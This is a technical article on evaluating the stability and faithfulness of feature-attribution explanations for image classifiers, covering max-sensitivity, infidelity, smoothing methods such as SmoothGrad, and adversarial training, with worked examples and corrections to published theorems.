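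In experiments on images, max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate can be almost proportional. Myana and colleagues estimated both from random draws with r = 0.1. On a ResNet101 network, integrated gradients had a max-sensitivity of 0.687 and a Lipschitz estimate of 0.0307, while a variant called Guided Integrated Gradients had 0.372 and 0.0166. In both cases the ratio is about 22.4, which is the typical length of such noise on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Random perturbations of so many pixels all have nearly the same length, so dividing by the length hardly affects the ranking of methods. None of the draws lands very close to x, where the Lipschitz ratio can become extreme.

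Readers cannot tell from the name alone which measure a paper used. *FRInGe*, for example, divides by the size of the perturbation but still calls the result Max Sensitivity.

### The radius and the two norms

A larger neighbourhood contains every point of a smaller one, so max-sensitivity never decreases as r grows, but it can increase suddenly. For example, at (1, 0.82), the max-sensitivity of the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) is 0 for r = 0.08 and √2 for r = 0.1.

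Yeh and colleagues set r to 0.1 for all their datasets. *NoiseGrad* (2021), which proposes averaging explanations over random changes to a model's weights, uses 0.2, and *FRInGe* uses 0.02, both with 10 draws. Scores from these three set-ups are not comparable.

The meaning of a radius also depends on the scale of the inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 allows changes of about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, about three times the 8-level shifts in the experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues. Noise of that size is probably visible, although Yeh and colleagues intended the perturbations to be insignificant. Many image pipelines divide pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.23 for ImageNet, so a radius of 0.1 on the divided values is only about 0.023 on the original scale. In a table with columns for income and age, a single radius makes sense only after the evaluator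 puts the columns on a common scale.

Yeh and colleagues follow research on adversarial attacks and measure input changes with the L∞ norm, the largest change in any single feature. Every pixel can then change by up to r independently. The Euclidean norm, L2, limits the total change across pixels. For a digit with 784 pixels, an L2 radius of 0.1 allows an average change of only about 0.004 per pixel if all of them change, so the neighbourhood is far smaller than under L∞ with the same radius.

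Yeh and colleagues measure the change in the explanation with the L2 norm by default, while *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest change in any one pixel's score. If a change with an L2 norm of 1 is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, its L∞ norm is 0.01.

The norm must be taken of the difference between the explanations. The formula in *NoiseGrad* does this, but the accompanying text describes subtracting one explanation's norm from the other's. If an explanation changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the difference has a Euclidean norm of √2, but both explanations have a norm of 1, so code that followed the text would compute a change of zero.

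### Rescaling the explanations

Multiplying every score in an explanation by ten also multiplies its max-sensitivity by ten. Different methods produce scores of very different sizes, so Yeh and colleagues divide each explanation by its norm (its length) before measuring the distance, so that only its direction matters.

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance s² equals 2 − 2·cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. This gives

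cos θ = 1 − s²/2

The score therefore ranges from 0, when the two explanations point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. A score of √2 (about 1.41) means they are orthogonal. Unrelated heatmaps with many positive and negative attributions are nearly orthogonal, so a score near √2 indicates that the explanation at the worst point has almost nothing in common with the original. If a method produces only non-negative attributions, the cosine cannot be negative, so the score cannot exceed √2.

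The gradient's score on CIFAR-10 was 1.15, so the cosine is 1 − 1.15²/2, or about 0.34, which is an angle of about 70 degrees. The table converts this and three other results from Yeh and colleagues.

| Explanation and dataset | Max-sensitivity | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, MNIST | 0.35 | 0.94 | 20° |
| Gradient (local), MNIST | 0.86 | 0.63 | 51° |
| Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 0.34 | 70° |
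| Optimum for square removal, ImageNet | 1.33 | 0.12 | 83° |

These scores are averages over 50 images, so the conversion is approximate. The average cosine can be lower than the value in the table but not higher, because the formula squares the score.

The last row is surprising because the same explanation had the lowest infidelity on ImageNet. Part of its instability may be sampling noise. Yeh and colleagues estimated the explanation from 20,000 random perturbations, fewer than two for each of the 12,544 blocks of 2 × 2 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph. Evaluators can check for this noise by computing a randomised explanation twice at the same x, since any distance between the two results comes from the method's randomness.

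Rescaling the explanations can greatly change how methods compare on max-sensitivity. Myana and colleagues do not rescale, and on ResNet101 their own method, ERIG, scored about 8,000 times lower than integrated gradients. A related measure in the same paper divides by the length of the explanation, and on that measure the gap was a factor of 28. ERIG was more stable on both measures, but most of the larger gap probably comes from the small size of its attributions.

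Rescaling also has drawbacks. If the gradient changes from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001), the rescaled distance is √2, even though the model is almost flat at both points. The rescaled distance is zero when the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (10, 10), even though the model has become ten times as responsive. An explanation whose scores are all zero has no direction, so the code needs a special rule for it.

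Scores also depend on how the explanations are rescaled. Captum divides the change by the length of the original explanation only, so its scores can exceed 2. A change from (1, 0) to (0, 3) scores √10, or about 3.2, under this rule and √2 under the rule that Yeh and colleagues describe. Their appendix lists scores of 2.32 for the gradient and 2.05 for integrated gradients on MNIST, although their main results give 0.56 and 0.47. Explanations of unit norm cannot score above 2, so the team probably rescaled differently for the appendix or not at all.

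### Why random draws give too low a score

The largest value in a sample can't exceed the largest value in the whole neighbourhood, so a sampled max-sensitivity is a lower bound on the true one. Extra draws can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Because the sampling errors all go in the same direction, averaging over more images does not remove them. Infidelity is an average, so its sampling errors go in both directions and tend to cancel over many images.

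The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.82) shows how large the error can be. Suppose the evaluator adds uniform noise u₁ and u₂, each between −0.1 and 0.1, to the two coordinates. The gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1) if 0.82 + u₂ > 1 + u₁, or u₂ − u₁ > 0.18. The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) fill a square with sides of 0.2 and an area of 0.04. The pairs that cause a flip fill a triangle in one corner, with two sides of 0.02 and an area of 0.0002. The probability of a flip is therefore 0.0002/0.04 = 0.005 per draw.

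The probability that n draws all miss the triangle is 0.995ⁿ. The estimate is then zero, although the true value is 1.41.

| Draws | Probability of missing the flip | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 600 | 0.05 | 1.34 |

With the 50 draws that Yeh and colleagues used, more than three out of four evaluators would report that this gradient is perfectly stable. More draws also tend to raise the score, so a method tested with 10 draws will tend to look more stable than the same method tested with 200.

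Images have far more than two features, which can make the problem worse. Suppose an explanation changes when the sum of an image's 784 pixel values rises by 20. Adding 0.1 to every pixel would raise the sum by 78. Random noise mostly cancels out, so the standard deviation of its sum is only about 1.6. A rise of 20 is about twelve standard deviations, so no practical number of random draws would find it.

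### Searching for the worst point

The alternative is to search for the worst perturbation, as Ghorbani and colleagues did in their attacks. Myana and colleagues compared both approaches at a radius of 0.1 on ImageNet. Their search starts from three random points per image and takes 100 steps from each, changing the pixels in the direction that most increases the angle between the original and the new explanation. After each step, it brings any pixel outside the neighbourhood back in. It also requires the predicted class to stay the same.

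ReLU networks need an extra step because their second derivative is zero away from the boundaries where the gradient jumps, which leaves the search no direction to follow. At (1, 0.82), for example, tiny changes to the input do not change the gradient of max(x₁, x₂), even though it jumps at the nearby diagonal. The team therefore replaced ReLU with softplus during the search, then measured the resulting perturbations on the original network.

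For integrated gradients on ResNet101, 50 random draws gave a score of 0.69 and the search gave a median of 2.04. The explanations had not been rescaled, so these numbers do not convert to angles. On the other five networks, the search raised the score of integrated gradients by a factor of 1.8 to 3.7. For ERIG the factor ranged from about 1.1 on ViT-Base to 13 on EfficientNet, so no fixed factor would correct a sampled score. The order of the three methods tested both ways stayed the same on every network, but their scores were very far apart, and methods with similar scores could easily change places.

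The search also gives only a lower bound on max-sensitivity, because it can stop at a local maximum and the condition on the predicted class may exclude the true maximum. It does not work for every attribution method either. Myana and colleagues left out Guided Integrated Gradients because its discrete steps make the explanation change abruptly, and another variant because the search would have required too much computation.

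*SAFARI* (2022) searches for the worst case with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most damaging perturbations found so far. The algorithm needs no derivatives, so it works with any explanation method. *SAFARI* also estimates how likely a misleading explanation is, using subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, u₂ − u₁ exceeds 0.1 with probability 0.125, and among those draws it exceeds 0.18 with probability 0.04. The overall probability of exceeding 0.18 is therefore 0.125 × 0.04 = 0.005, and each factor is much easier to estimate than the product.

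The choice between sampling and searching depends on the threat. A hospital worried about scanner noise may reasonably care little about perturbations that random noise would never produce, but someone who expects deliberate manipulation needs to search for them. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* makes a similar distinction, treating adversarial perturbations as a case of the worst-case problem where the aim is to manipulate the explanation without changing the model's output. Max-sensitivity is defined as a worst case, so an evaluator who reports a sampled score as max-sensitivity is claiming more than they measured.

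### Average sensitivity

Bhatt and colleagues define average sensitivity as well as max-sensitivity. Average sensitivity is the expected distance between the explanation at x and the explanation at a random point in the neighbourhood. Random sampling suits it well because the estimate is correct on average for any number of draws.

But an average can hide a rare, large change. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, the average change is 0.005·√2, or about 0.007, which suggests near-perfect stability even though the explanation reverses completely in one corner of the neighbourhood. The average describes the effect of random noise fairly well but is a poor guide to the worst case.

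Average sensitivity and max-sensitivity can rank methods differently. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) reports both for the same methods on five image classifiers. One method, VarGrad, scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the input. On the VGG16 network, VarGrad had a lower average sensitivity than SmoothGrad (0.599 against 0.784) but a higher max-sensitivity (0.949 against 0.913), apparently because it is steadier most of the time but changes more in the worst cases. The same reversal occurred on three of the other four networks.

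Average sensitivity is also easier to optimise. Decker and colleagues combined several explanations into a weighted average and looked for the weights that made the result most stable. With average squared distance as the measure, this is a quadratic problem that standard software can solve. The combination they found by optimising average sensitivity also had the lowest max-sensitivity of all the explanations they tested, on all five networks.

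### Comparing only inputs with the same output

Max-sensitivity penalises an explanation even when it changes because the model's output has changed. Bhatt and colleagues therefore restrict the neighbourhood to points z from the dataset that lie within radius r of x and satisfy f(z) = f(x). They argue that an explanation should vary in proportion to changes in the system it explains, so it should be especially stable where the output does not change.

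At (1, 0.82), where the output is 1, the condition on the output lowers the score from √2 to 0, even without the limit to points from the dataset. With r = 0.1, the second coordinate cannot rise above 0.92, so the output stays at 1 only if the first coordinate does, and the gradient is (1, 0) at all such points. Every point where the gradient flips has an output of less than 0.92, so the condition excludes changes in the explanation that accompany a real change in the output. Using points from the dataset also avoids artificial inputs unlike anything in the training data.

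The restriction does not show whether the remaining changes are faults. For example, the points (1, 0.95) and (0.95, 1) differ by only 0.05 in each coordinate and both give an output of exactly 1, but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second. Both gradients are correct, because a different feature determines the output at each point, but the restricted score is still √2.

The meaning of "same output" is also unclear for a classifier. If f(x) is the predicted class, the condition allows the probability of that class to fall from 0.99 to 0.51, a change that a good explanation might well reflect. If f(x) is the probability itself, hardly any two inputs will match exactly. The condition would then exclude the two bull mastiff photographs from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whose probabilities differ by only 0.0001, although it should include such pairs. A tolerance would solve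 this problem, but the evaluator would have to choose its size.

Finally, a dataset may contain no suitable neighbours. Two different photographs almost never agree to within 0.1 at every pixel. If x belongs to the dataset, it may be the only point in its neighbourhood, and the score is zero for every explanation method. A larger radius includes more points, but they differ from x by more than a slight change. The definition works better for tables with few columns and many rows, where close neighbours are common. For images, evaluators can keep using artificial perturbations and require only that the predicted class stays the same, as both Ghorbani and colleagues and Myana and colleagues do in their searches.

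## Smoothing an explanation to lower both scores

If an explanation jumps between neighbouring inputs, one way to steady it is to average it with the explanations around it. Yeh and colleagues write the smoothed explanation as follows:

Φₖ(f, x) = ∫ Φ(f, z)·k(x, z) dz

The kernel k gives each nearby input z a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If Φ is the gradient and k is a Gaussian centred on x, the smoothed explanation is SmoothGrad. Yeh and colleagues use a uniform kernel in their experiments, which gives every point within a fixed smoothing radius the same weight. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) presents five kernels. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) reports that a uniform kernel was more robust than a Gaussian one on some similarity measures, but that neither was best overall.

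Yeh and colleagues argue that moderate smoothing can lower both infidelity and max-sensitivity. Smoothing can also make an explanation more stable but less faithful. A very wide kernel makes the explanation almost constant, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* cites evidence that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness.

### A curve with ripples

The function f(x) = x³/3 + 0.1·sin(20x) shows how this can happen. It is a gentle cubic curve with small, steep ripples. Its gradient is x² + 2·cos(20x), which equals 2 at x = 0. Suppose the evaluator perturbs the input by +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability and measures max-sensitivity within a radius of 0.1.

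The gradient predicts that moving from 0 to 0.5 will raise the output by 1, but the output falls by 0.013 because the ripple goes up and down several times on the way. The infidelity is therefore 1.03. The gradient is also unstable. It changes from 2 at x = 0 to −0.82 at x = 0.1, so the max-sensitivity is 2.82.

Averaging the gradient over the interval from x − s to x + s gives the slope of the straight line between the two ends of the curve:

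Φₖ(f, x) = [f(x + s) − f(x − s)] / 2s

The table gives the result at x = 0 for several smoothing radii s.

| Smoothing radius | Smoothed gradient | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 2.00 | 1.03 | 2.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Both scores improve until the radius reaches 0.5. Beyond that, the explanation becomes more stable but less faithful. The formula for the smoothed gradient shows why:

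Φₖ(f, x) = x² + s²/3 + 2·cos(20x)·sin(20s)/(20s)

Smoothing multiplies the ripple's slope by sin(20s)/(20s), which approaches zero as s grows. It also adds s²/3 to the gradient, because a wide interval includes the steep outer parts of the cubic. At a radius of 2, this added term dominates, and the smoothed gradient is much larger than the actual slope around zero.

Max-sensitivity does not fall steadily between the radii in the table. At s = 0.157, the interval covers one full ripple, so the ripple cancels out, leaving a max-sensitivity of 0.01 and an infidelity of 0.0003. A small radius that matches the scale of the ripples can thus give a more stable explanation than a much larger one.

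### The best smoothing radius

It is no accident that the infidelity is lowest when the smoothing radius equals the size of the perturbations. Suppose the evaluator adds or subtracts h with equal probability. The explanation is a single slope, Φ, and it predicts a change of hΦ in each direction. The actual changes are f(x + h) − f(x) on the right and f(x) − f(x − h) on the left. The squared error is smallest when hΦ is the average of the two:

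Φ* = [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

This is the smoothed gradient with s = h. It has the lowest possible infidelity for any function of one variable, though another radius may give the same slope. The infidelity is zero in the example because the curve is symmetric about the origin, so the changes to the left and right are equal. Some error remains at most other points.

A similar result holds for any number of features if the perturbations are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The explanation with the lowest infidelity is M⁻¹c, as in linear regression. Here M is σ² times the identity matrix, and a standard result called Stein's lemma gives c = σ²·E[∇f(x − I)]. The σ² cancels:

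Φ* = E[∇f(x − I)]

This is SmoothGrad with noise of the same σ. Drawing Gaussian perturbations, as *FRInGe* does, therefore guarantees that no explanation can score better than SmoothGrad at that noise level, apart from sampling error.

Smoothing improves faithfulness only when the perturbations are large enough that the ripples matter little. With perturbations of ±0.5 on the rippled curve, smoothing with a radius of 0.1 lowered the infidelity by almost a factor of five. If the evaluator uses perturbations of ±0.01 instead, the plain gradient is almost exactly right, and the same smoothing raises the infidelity from about 0.00000002 to about 0.0001, a factor of more than 6,000.

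### Why smoothing lowers max-sensitivity

Theorem 4.1 of Yeh and colleagues states that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the weighted average of the original explanation's max-sensitivity at nearby points:

SENS_MAX(Φₖ, f, x, r) ≤ ∫ SENS_MAX(Φ, f, z, r)·k(x, z) dz

The proof is short. Move the input from x to x + u. If the kernel moves with it, each point z in the old average corresponds to the point z + u in the new one, with the same weight. The change in the smoothed explanation is therefore a weighted average of individual changes:

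Φₖ(f, x + u) − Φₖ(f, x) = ∫ [Φ(f, z + u) − Φ(f, z)]·k(x, z) dz

The length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, and each change is at most the max-sensitivity at its own z. Both bounds hold for every u within the radius r, including the one that causes the largest change.

The proof requires a kernel that keeps its shape as it moves, a condition Yeh and colleagues do not list. Gaussian and uniform noise meet this condition. A program that clips noisy pixels to the valid brightness range may not, because clipping affects pixels near black or white more than others.

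The proof also assumes an exact average, whereas SmoothGrad averages over a finite number of noisy copies. If it draws new noise each time, two explanations of the same input will differ slightly, and this difference adds to the max-sensitivity. Reusing the same noise for every input removes this difference, and the proof then applies to the finite average.

The theorem compares the smoothed explanation with an average over the neighbourhood, so it does not guarantee an improvement at every input. For example, the gradient of f(x) = |x| is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. At x = 0.5, the gradient is constant within a radius of 0.1, so its max-sensitivity is zero. Smoothing with a radius of 1 spreads the jump at zero over the interval from −1 to 1, where the smoothed gradient equals x. The max-sensitivity at 0.5 therefore rises to 0.1.

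A more serious problem is that the theorem covers only unscaled explanations, while Yeh and colleagues rescale explanations to unit length before measuring max-sensitivity. For |x| at x = 0.05, smoothing lowers max-sensitivity from 2 to 0.1, within the theorem's limit of 0.2. But rescaling turns the smoothed gradient back into 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, so max-sensitivity returns to 2. When averaging mostly cancels an explanation out, rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the improvements in the experiments.

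### When smoothing lowers infidelity

Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which smoothing also lowers infidelity. Let Δ(x) be the drop in output when the evaluator subtracts a perturbation I from x. Let P(z) = IᵀΦ(f, z) be the drop that the explanation at a neighbouring point z predicts. The argument uses three averages, each taken over the perturbations and over the neighbours as weighted by the kernel:

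- Q is the average of (P(z) − Δ(x))², the error from using a neighbour's explanation to predict the drop at x.
- V is the average of (Δ(z) − Δ(x))², the variation in the model's own drops across the neighbourhood.
- N is the average of (P(z) − Δ(z))², the average infidelity of the original explanation across the neighbourhood.

Yeh and colleagues define two constants from these quantities. C₁ is V/Q, which is small when the model's behaviour varies much less across the neighbourhood than the explanation's predictions do. C₂ is the infidelity of the smoothed explanation divided by Q. It cannot exceed 1, because the square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares. It is well below 1 when the explanations at some neighbours overestimate the drop and those at others underestimate it, so that their errors cancel.

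By the definition of C₂, the infidelity of the smoothed explanation is C₂·Q. The remaining step is to relate Q to N. The error P(z) − Δ(x) is the sum of P(z) − Δ(z) and Δ(z) − Δ(x). Squaring, averaging and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, gives

Q ≤ N + 2√(QV) = N + 2√C₁·Q

Moving the last term to the left gives Q(1 − 2√C₁) ≤ N. If the bracket is positive, dividing by it produces the theorem:

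INFD(Φₖ, f, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) · N

The bracket is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. The condition printed in the paper, C₁ ≤ 1/√2 (about 0.707), is too weak. On the rippled curve with a smoothing radius of 2, C₁ at x = 0 is about 0.702, which satisfies the printed condition. But the bracket, 1 − 2√0.702, is then about −0.68, so the formula would require the infidelity to be zero or negative. The actual infidelity is 0.49.

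The error is easy to correct, and a different last step improves the result. Applying the triangle inequality to the same sum gives √Q ≤ √N + √V, which leads to

INFD(Φₖ, f, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − √C₁)² · N

This bound is at least as tight as the original and holds for any C₁ below 1.

Neither bound guarantees an improvement unless the factor in front of N is at most 1, which in the original version means C₂ ≤ 1 − 2√C₁. If C₁ is 0.01, C₂ can be as high as 0.8, but if C₁ is 0.16, C₂ must be 0.2 or less. The neighbours' errors therefore have to cancel more thoroughly as the model's behaviour becomes more variable.

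For the rippled curve with a smoothing radius of 0.1, the values at x = 0 are C₁ ≈ 0.043 and C₂ ≈ 0.53. These give a factor of about 0.90, so the theorem guarantees that the smoothed gradient's infidelity is slightly lower than the neighbourhood average. That average is 0.43, so the upper bound is 0.39. The smoothed gradient's actual infidelity is 0.22.

Yeh and colleagues say that the average infidelity nearby is usually very close to the infidelity at x. Here the average is 0.43, less than half the 1.03 at x, because the ripple is steepest at x = 0. If the original explanation is instead unusually good at x, smoothing can make it worse there while still improving on the nearby average.

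The paper defines C₁ and C₂ as maxima over all inputs, which makes the condition harder to meet. Far from zero, for example, the cubic's curvature raises C₂ on the rippled curve to about 0.95, too high for any guarantee. But the proof requires only the values at one input, so an evaluator can check the condition separately for each image. This requires computing explanations at many neighbours and running the model on perturbed versions of each, so measuring the smoothed explanation's infidelity directly is usually simpler.

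### Instability that exceeds the model's own

Theorem C.1 in the same paper connects the two metrics more directly. If an explanation varies much more than the model does, it must predict badly somewhere nearby. The theorem uses robust infidelity, which is the highest infidelity at any point within a radius r of x, and two measures of variation:

- A(x) is the largest average change in the explanation's predictions, IᵀΦ, when x moves by up to r.
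- B(x) is the largest change in the model's output for the same movement, and B(x − I) is the corresponding change at the perturbed inputs.

The robust infidelity is then at least

[(A(x) − B(x) − B(x − I)) / 2]²

For the rippled curve with r = 0.1, A is 1.41, B(x) is 0.10 and B(x − I) is 0.08. The limit is (1.23/2)², or about 0.38, so at least one point within 0.1 of zero must have an infidelity of 0.38 or more. The infidelity at x = 0 is 1.03.

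The formula also needs A(x) to be larger than the other two terms together, a condition the paper omits. A linear model with its gradient as the explanation has an infidelity of zero everywhere. A(x) is also zero because the gradient never changes, but the model's output does change, so the bracket is negative and its square is positive. Without the condition, the formula would wrongly rule out an infidelity of zero.

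Yeh and colleagues show that A(x) is at most the max-sensitivity multiplied by the average length of the perturbations. A(x) can therefore be low even when max-sensitivity is high. For example, if the attribution scores change only for features that the perturbations leave alone, such as black background pixels with a black baseline, the explanation can have a high max-sensitivity and still predict the changes in the model's output perfectly.

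### What smoothing did in the experiments

Yeh and colleagues smoothed the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, using 200 noisy copies of each image and a smoothing radius of 0.2 on every dataset. They trained their own MNIST network to above 99 percent accuracy and used a CIFAR-10 network with 94 percent accuracy. To measure infidelity, they used the noisy baseline perturbation for local explanations and square removal for global ones. The table shows results for two of the three methods.

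| Dataset and explanation | Max-sensitivity, before → after | Infidelity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, local gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, local integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| MNIST, global gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| MNIST, global integrated gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
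| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Smoothing lowered the score in 22 of the 24 comparisons, including those for Guided Backpropagation. The gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and Guided Backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet (0.15) did not change to two decimal places, although the paper says that smoothing improved both scores for every method and dataset.

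Smoothing reduced infidelity by widely varying amounts. It cut the local gradient's infidelity by more than half on MNIST, but cut that of integrated gradients by less than 1 percent on CIFAR-10 and about 4 percent on ImageNet. The scores are averages over 50 images without error bars, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. Smoothed explanations also still had much higher infidelity than the best possible explanation. On ImageNet, the explanation optimised for square removal had an infidelity of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the smoothed gradient.

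Yeh and colleagues applied optimal scaling before measuring infidelity, so smoothing could not lower infidelity just by changing the overall size of the scores. This is a harder test than the rippled curve, which has only one feature. Scaling would turn any non-zero slope there into the best one, and every row of the earlier table would have an infidelity of zero. The improvement on MNIST must therefore come from better proportions between the pixels' scores.

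In a separate experiment on MNIST, the team varied the smoothing radius for the local gradient from 0.1 to 2.0. As the radius grew, max-sensitivity decreased, while infidelity first decreased and then gradually rose, the same pattern as on the rippled curve. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 2.0 changes each pixel by 1 on average, the full difference between black and white, so the explanation averages gradients from images in which the digit has almost disappeared.

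### Smoothing the model instead

SmoothGrad can also be interpreted as a perfectly accurate local explanation of a slightly different model. That model, fₖ, adds noise to its input many times and averages the outputs of f. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the gradient of fₖ is exactly SmoothGrad for f.

Replacing the ReLU units with softplus has a similar effect. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) uses a softplus whose parameter β controls how sharply the function bends. For a single-layer network, the paper proves that the gradient of the softplus version equals the SmoothGrad average over infinitely many samples, for noise that closely resembles a Gaussian. Larger values of β correspond to less noise. The exact equivalence does not extend to deeper networks. In the paper's experiments, both methods made explanations much harder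 to manipulate, but the softplus version needs only one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

A developer who can retrain the model can also use adversarial training, which searches for the small perturbation that most increases the loss on each training image, then trains the network on the perturbed image. Yeh and colleagues argue that this also reduces the model's curvature, which would lower both scores because a nearly linear model's gradient explains it well and hardly changes from point to point.

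Their theoretical argument has a gap. They prove that the adversarial loss is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties for steep slopes and high curvature, and conclude that minimising the adversarial loss effectively minimises the penalties too. The bound does show that small penalties keep the adversarial loss close to the ordinary loss, but the adversarial loss can be small even when the penalties are large. For example, suppose the output around an input is 20 + 0.1·sin(20x) and a high output is correct. No small perturbation brings the output near the decision threshold, so the adversarial loss is almost zero, yet the gradient swings between −2 and 2.

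The case for adversarial training therefore depends on experiments. Yeh and colleagues compared global explanations of an ordinary MNIST network with those of an adversarially trained one.

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity, ordinary → robust | Infidelity, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.32 → 0.21 | 2.42 → 0.36 |
| Smoothed gradient | 1.82 → 0.13 | 1.88 → 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.05 → 0.16 | 1.78 → 0.21 |
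| SHAP | 0.35 → 0.23 | 1.20 → 0.14 |
| Optimum for square removal | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.46 → 0.06 |

Every score is lower for the robust network. But the ordinary network's max-sensitivities for the gradient and integrated gradients are the appendix values that conflict with the main results, so the gradient's elevenfold drop may partly reflect a difference in rescaling. The SHAP and optimum rows are more reliable because they match the main results exactly. Max-sensitivity fell by about a third for SHAP and about half for the optimum.

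Infidelity is also hard to compare between models, because halving every output of a model cuts its infidelity to a quarter even though the explanations are no better. A robust model's output probably also changes less when the evaluator removes part of the image. One way to allow for this is to compare each explanation's infidelity with the optimum for the same model. The gradient's infidelity was about five times the optimum on the ordinary network and about six times on the robust one, so by this standard the gradient was no better on the robust network. Smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity on the robust network only from 0.36 to 0.35.

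More recent results on adversarial training are mixed. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested the gradient and integrated gradients on three image datasets. Adversarial training concentrated the attribution scores on fewer pixels, and the heatmaps changed less when the team added Gaussian noise to the images. But relative output stability, the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the model's output, got worse in all six comparisons. For the gradient on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12, where lower is better. This may be partly because a robust model's output changes less, so the ratio can rise even when the explanation is steadier.

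The team then added a Gaussian blur to an intermediate layer of the network during adversarial training. This improved relative output stability in all six cases, to 11.77 in the Fashion-MNIST example, but never quite to the ordinary network's level. The retrained models also lost accuracy. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 96.3 percent to 70.8 percent with adversarial training alone and to 66.6 percent with the blur added. That loss is too large to accept just for steadier heatmaps, so adversarial training makes sense mainly for developers who already need a robust model.

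### Robustness at the cost of faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, are less optimistic about smoothing. They prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model already provides robust explanations. For other models, they show that combining the model with a kernel makes explanations strictly more robust but possibly less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

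This result does not contradict Yeh and colleagues, who claim only that the right amount of smoothing can improve both scores. On the rippled curve, smoothing over a radius of 0.5 improves both scores for perturbations of ±0.5, but increasing the radius from 0.5 to 2 lowers max-sensitivity and raises infidelity. For perturbations of ±0.01, even a radius of 0.1 makes the explanation far less faithful. Whether smoothing involves a trade-off depends on how much has already been applied and on the size of the perturbations.

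The deeper disagreement is over whether small-scale fluctuations in the gradient are noise. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) argues that when these fluctuations are sharp, the gradient at a single point is less meaningful than an average over neighbouring points. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the grainy look of gradient heatmaps reflects fine detail that the network uses. An explanation that omits this detail describes a smoother function than the one the network computes.

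Mehrpanah and colleagues measure a heatmap's graininess by its expected frequency. They split the heatmap into patterns, from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency), and average the frequencies, weighting each by its strength. They measure lost faithfulness by the "explanation gap", the difference in expected frequency between the original and the smoothed explanation. They also trained networks with smoothed versions of ReLU on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Smoother units produced less grainy gradients, so their explanations needed less smoothing afterwards.

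The explanation gap counts removing fine detail as a loss by definition, whereas a smoother explanation gets a better infidelity score if it predicts the model's output better. Infidelity is the more relevant test for someone who wants to know how a network responds when part of an image is removed. But someone looking for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit may need the fine detail, which smoothing could hide.

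*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) shows how the choice of test affects the result. Its method, MeTFA, approximates the median of many noisy explanations instead of the mean. MeTFA slightly lowered the scores of some explanation methods on standard faithfulness tests such as insertion and deletion, but raised scores significantly on versions of the tests designed to resist noise. The paper suggests that unsmoothed explanations do well on the standard tests by overfitting to fragile features or artefacts. This is plausible, but a noise-robust test may also favour smoothed explanations, as Gaussian perturbations favour SmoothGrad.

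The stability from smoothing also has limits. *On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) found that smoothed explanations were better than the plain gradient in some settings and worse in others. It also found that smoothing protects mainly against additive attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel. Attacks that combined additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate the explanations. Max-sensitivity does not detect most of this weakness, because its neighbourhood contains only small changes to each feature. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it can change the values along a sharp edge by far more than 0.1, which places the shifted image outside the neighbourhood.

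## How Captum, Quantus and recent papers compute the scores

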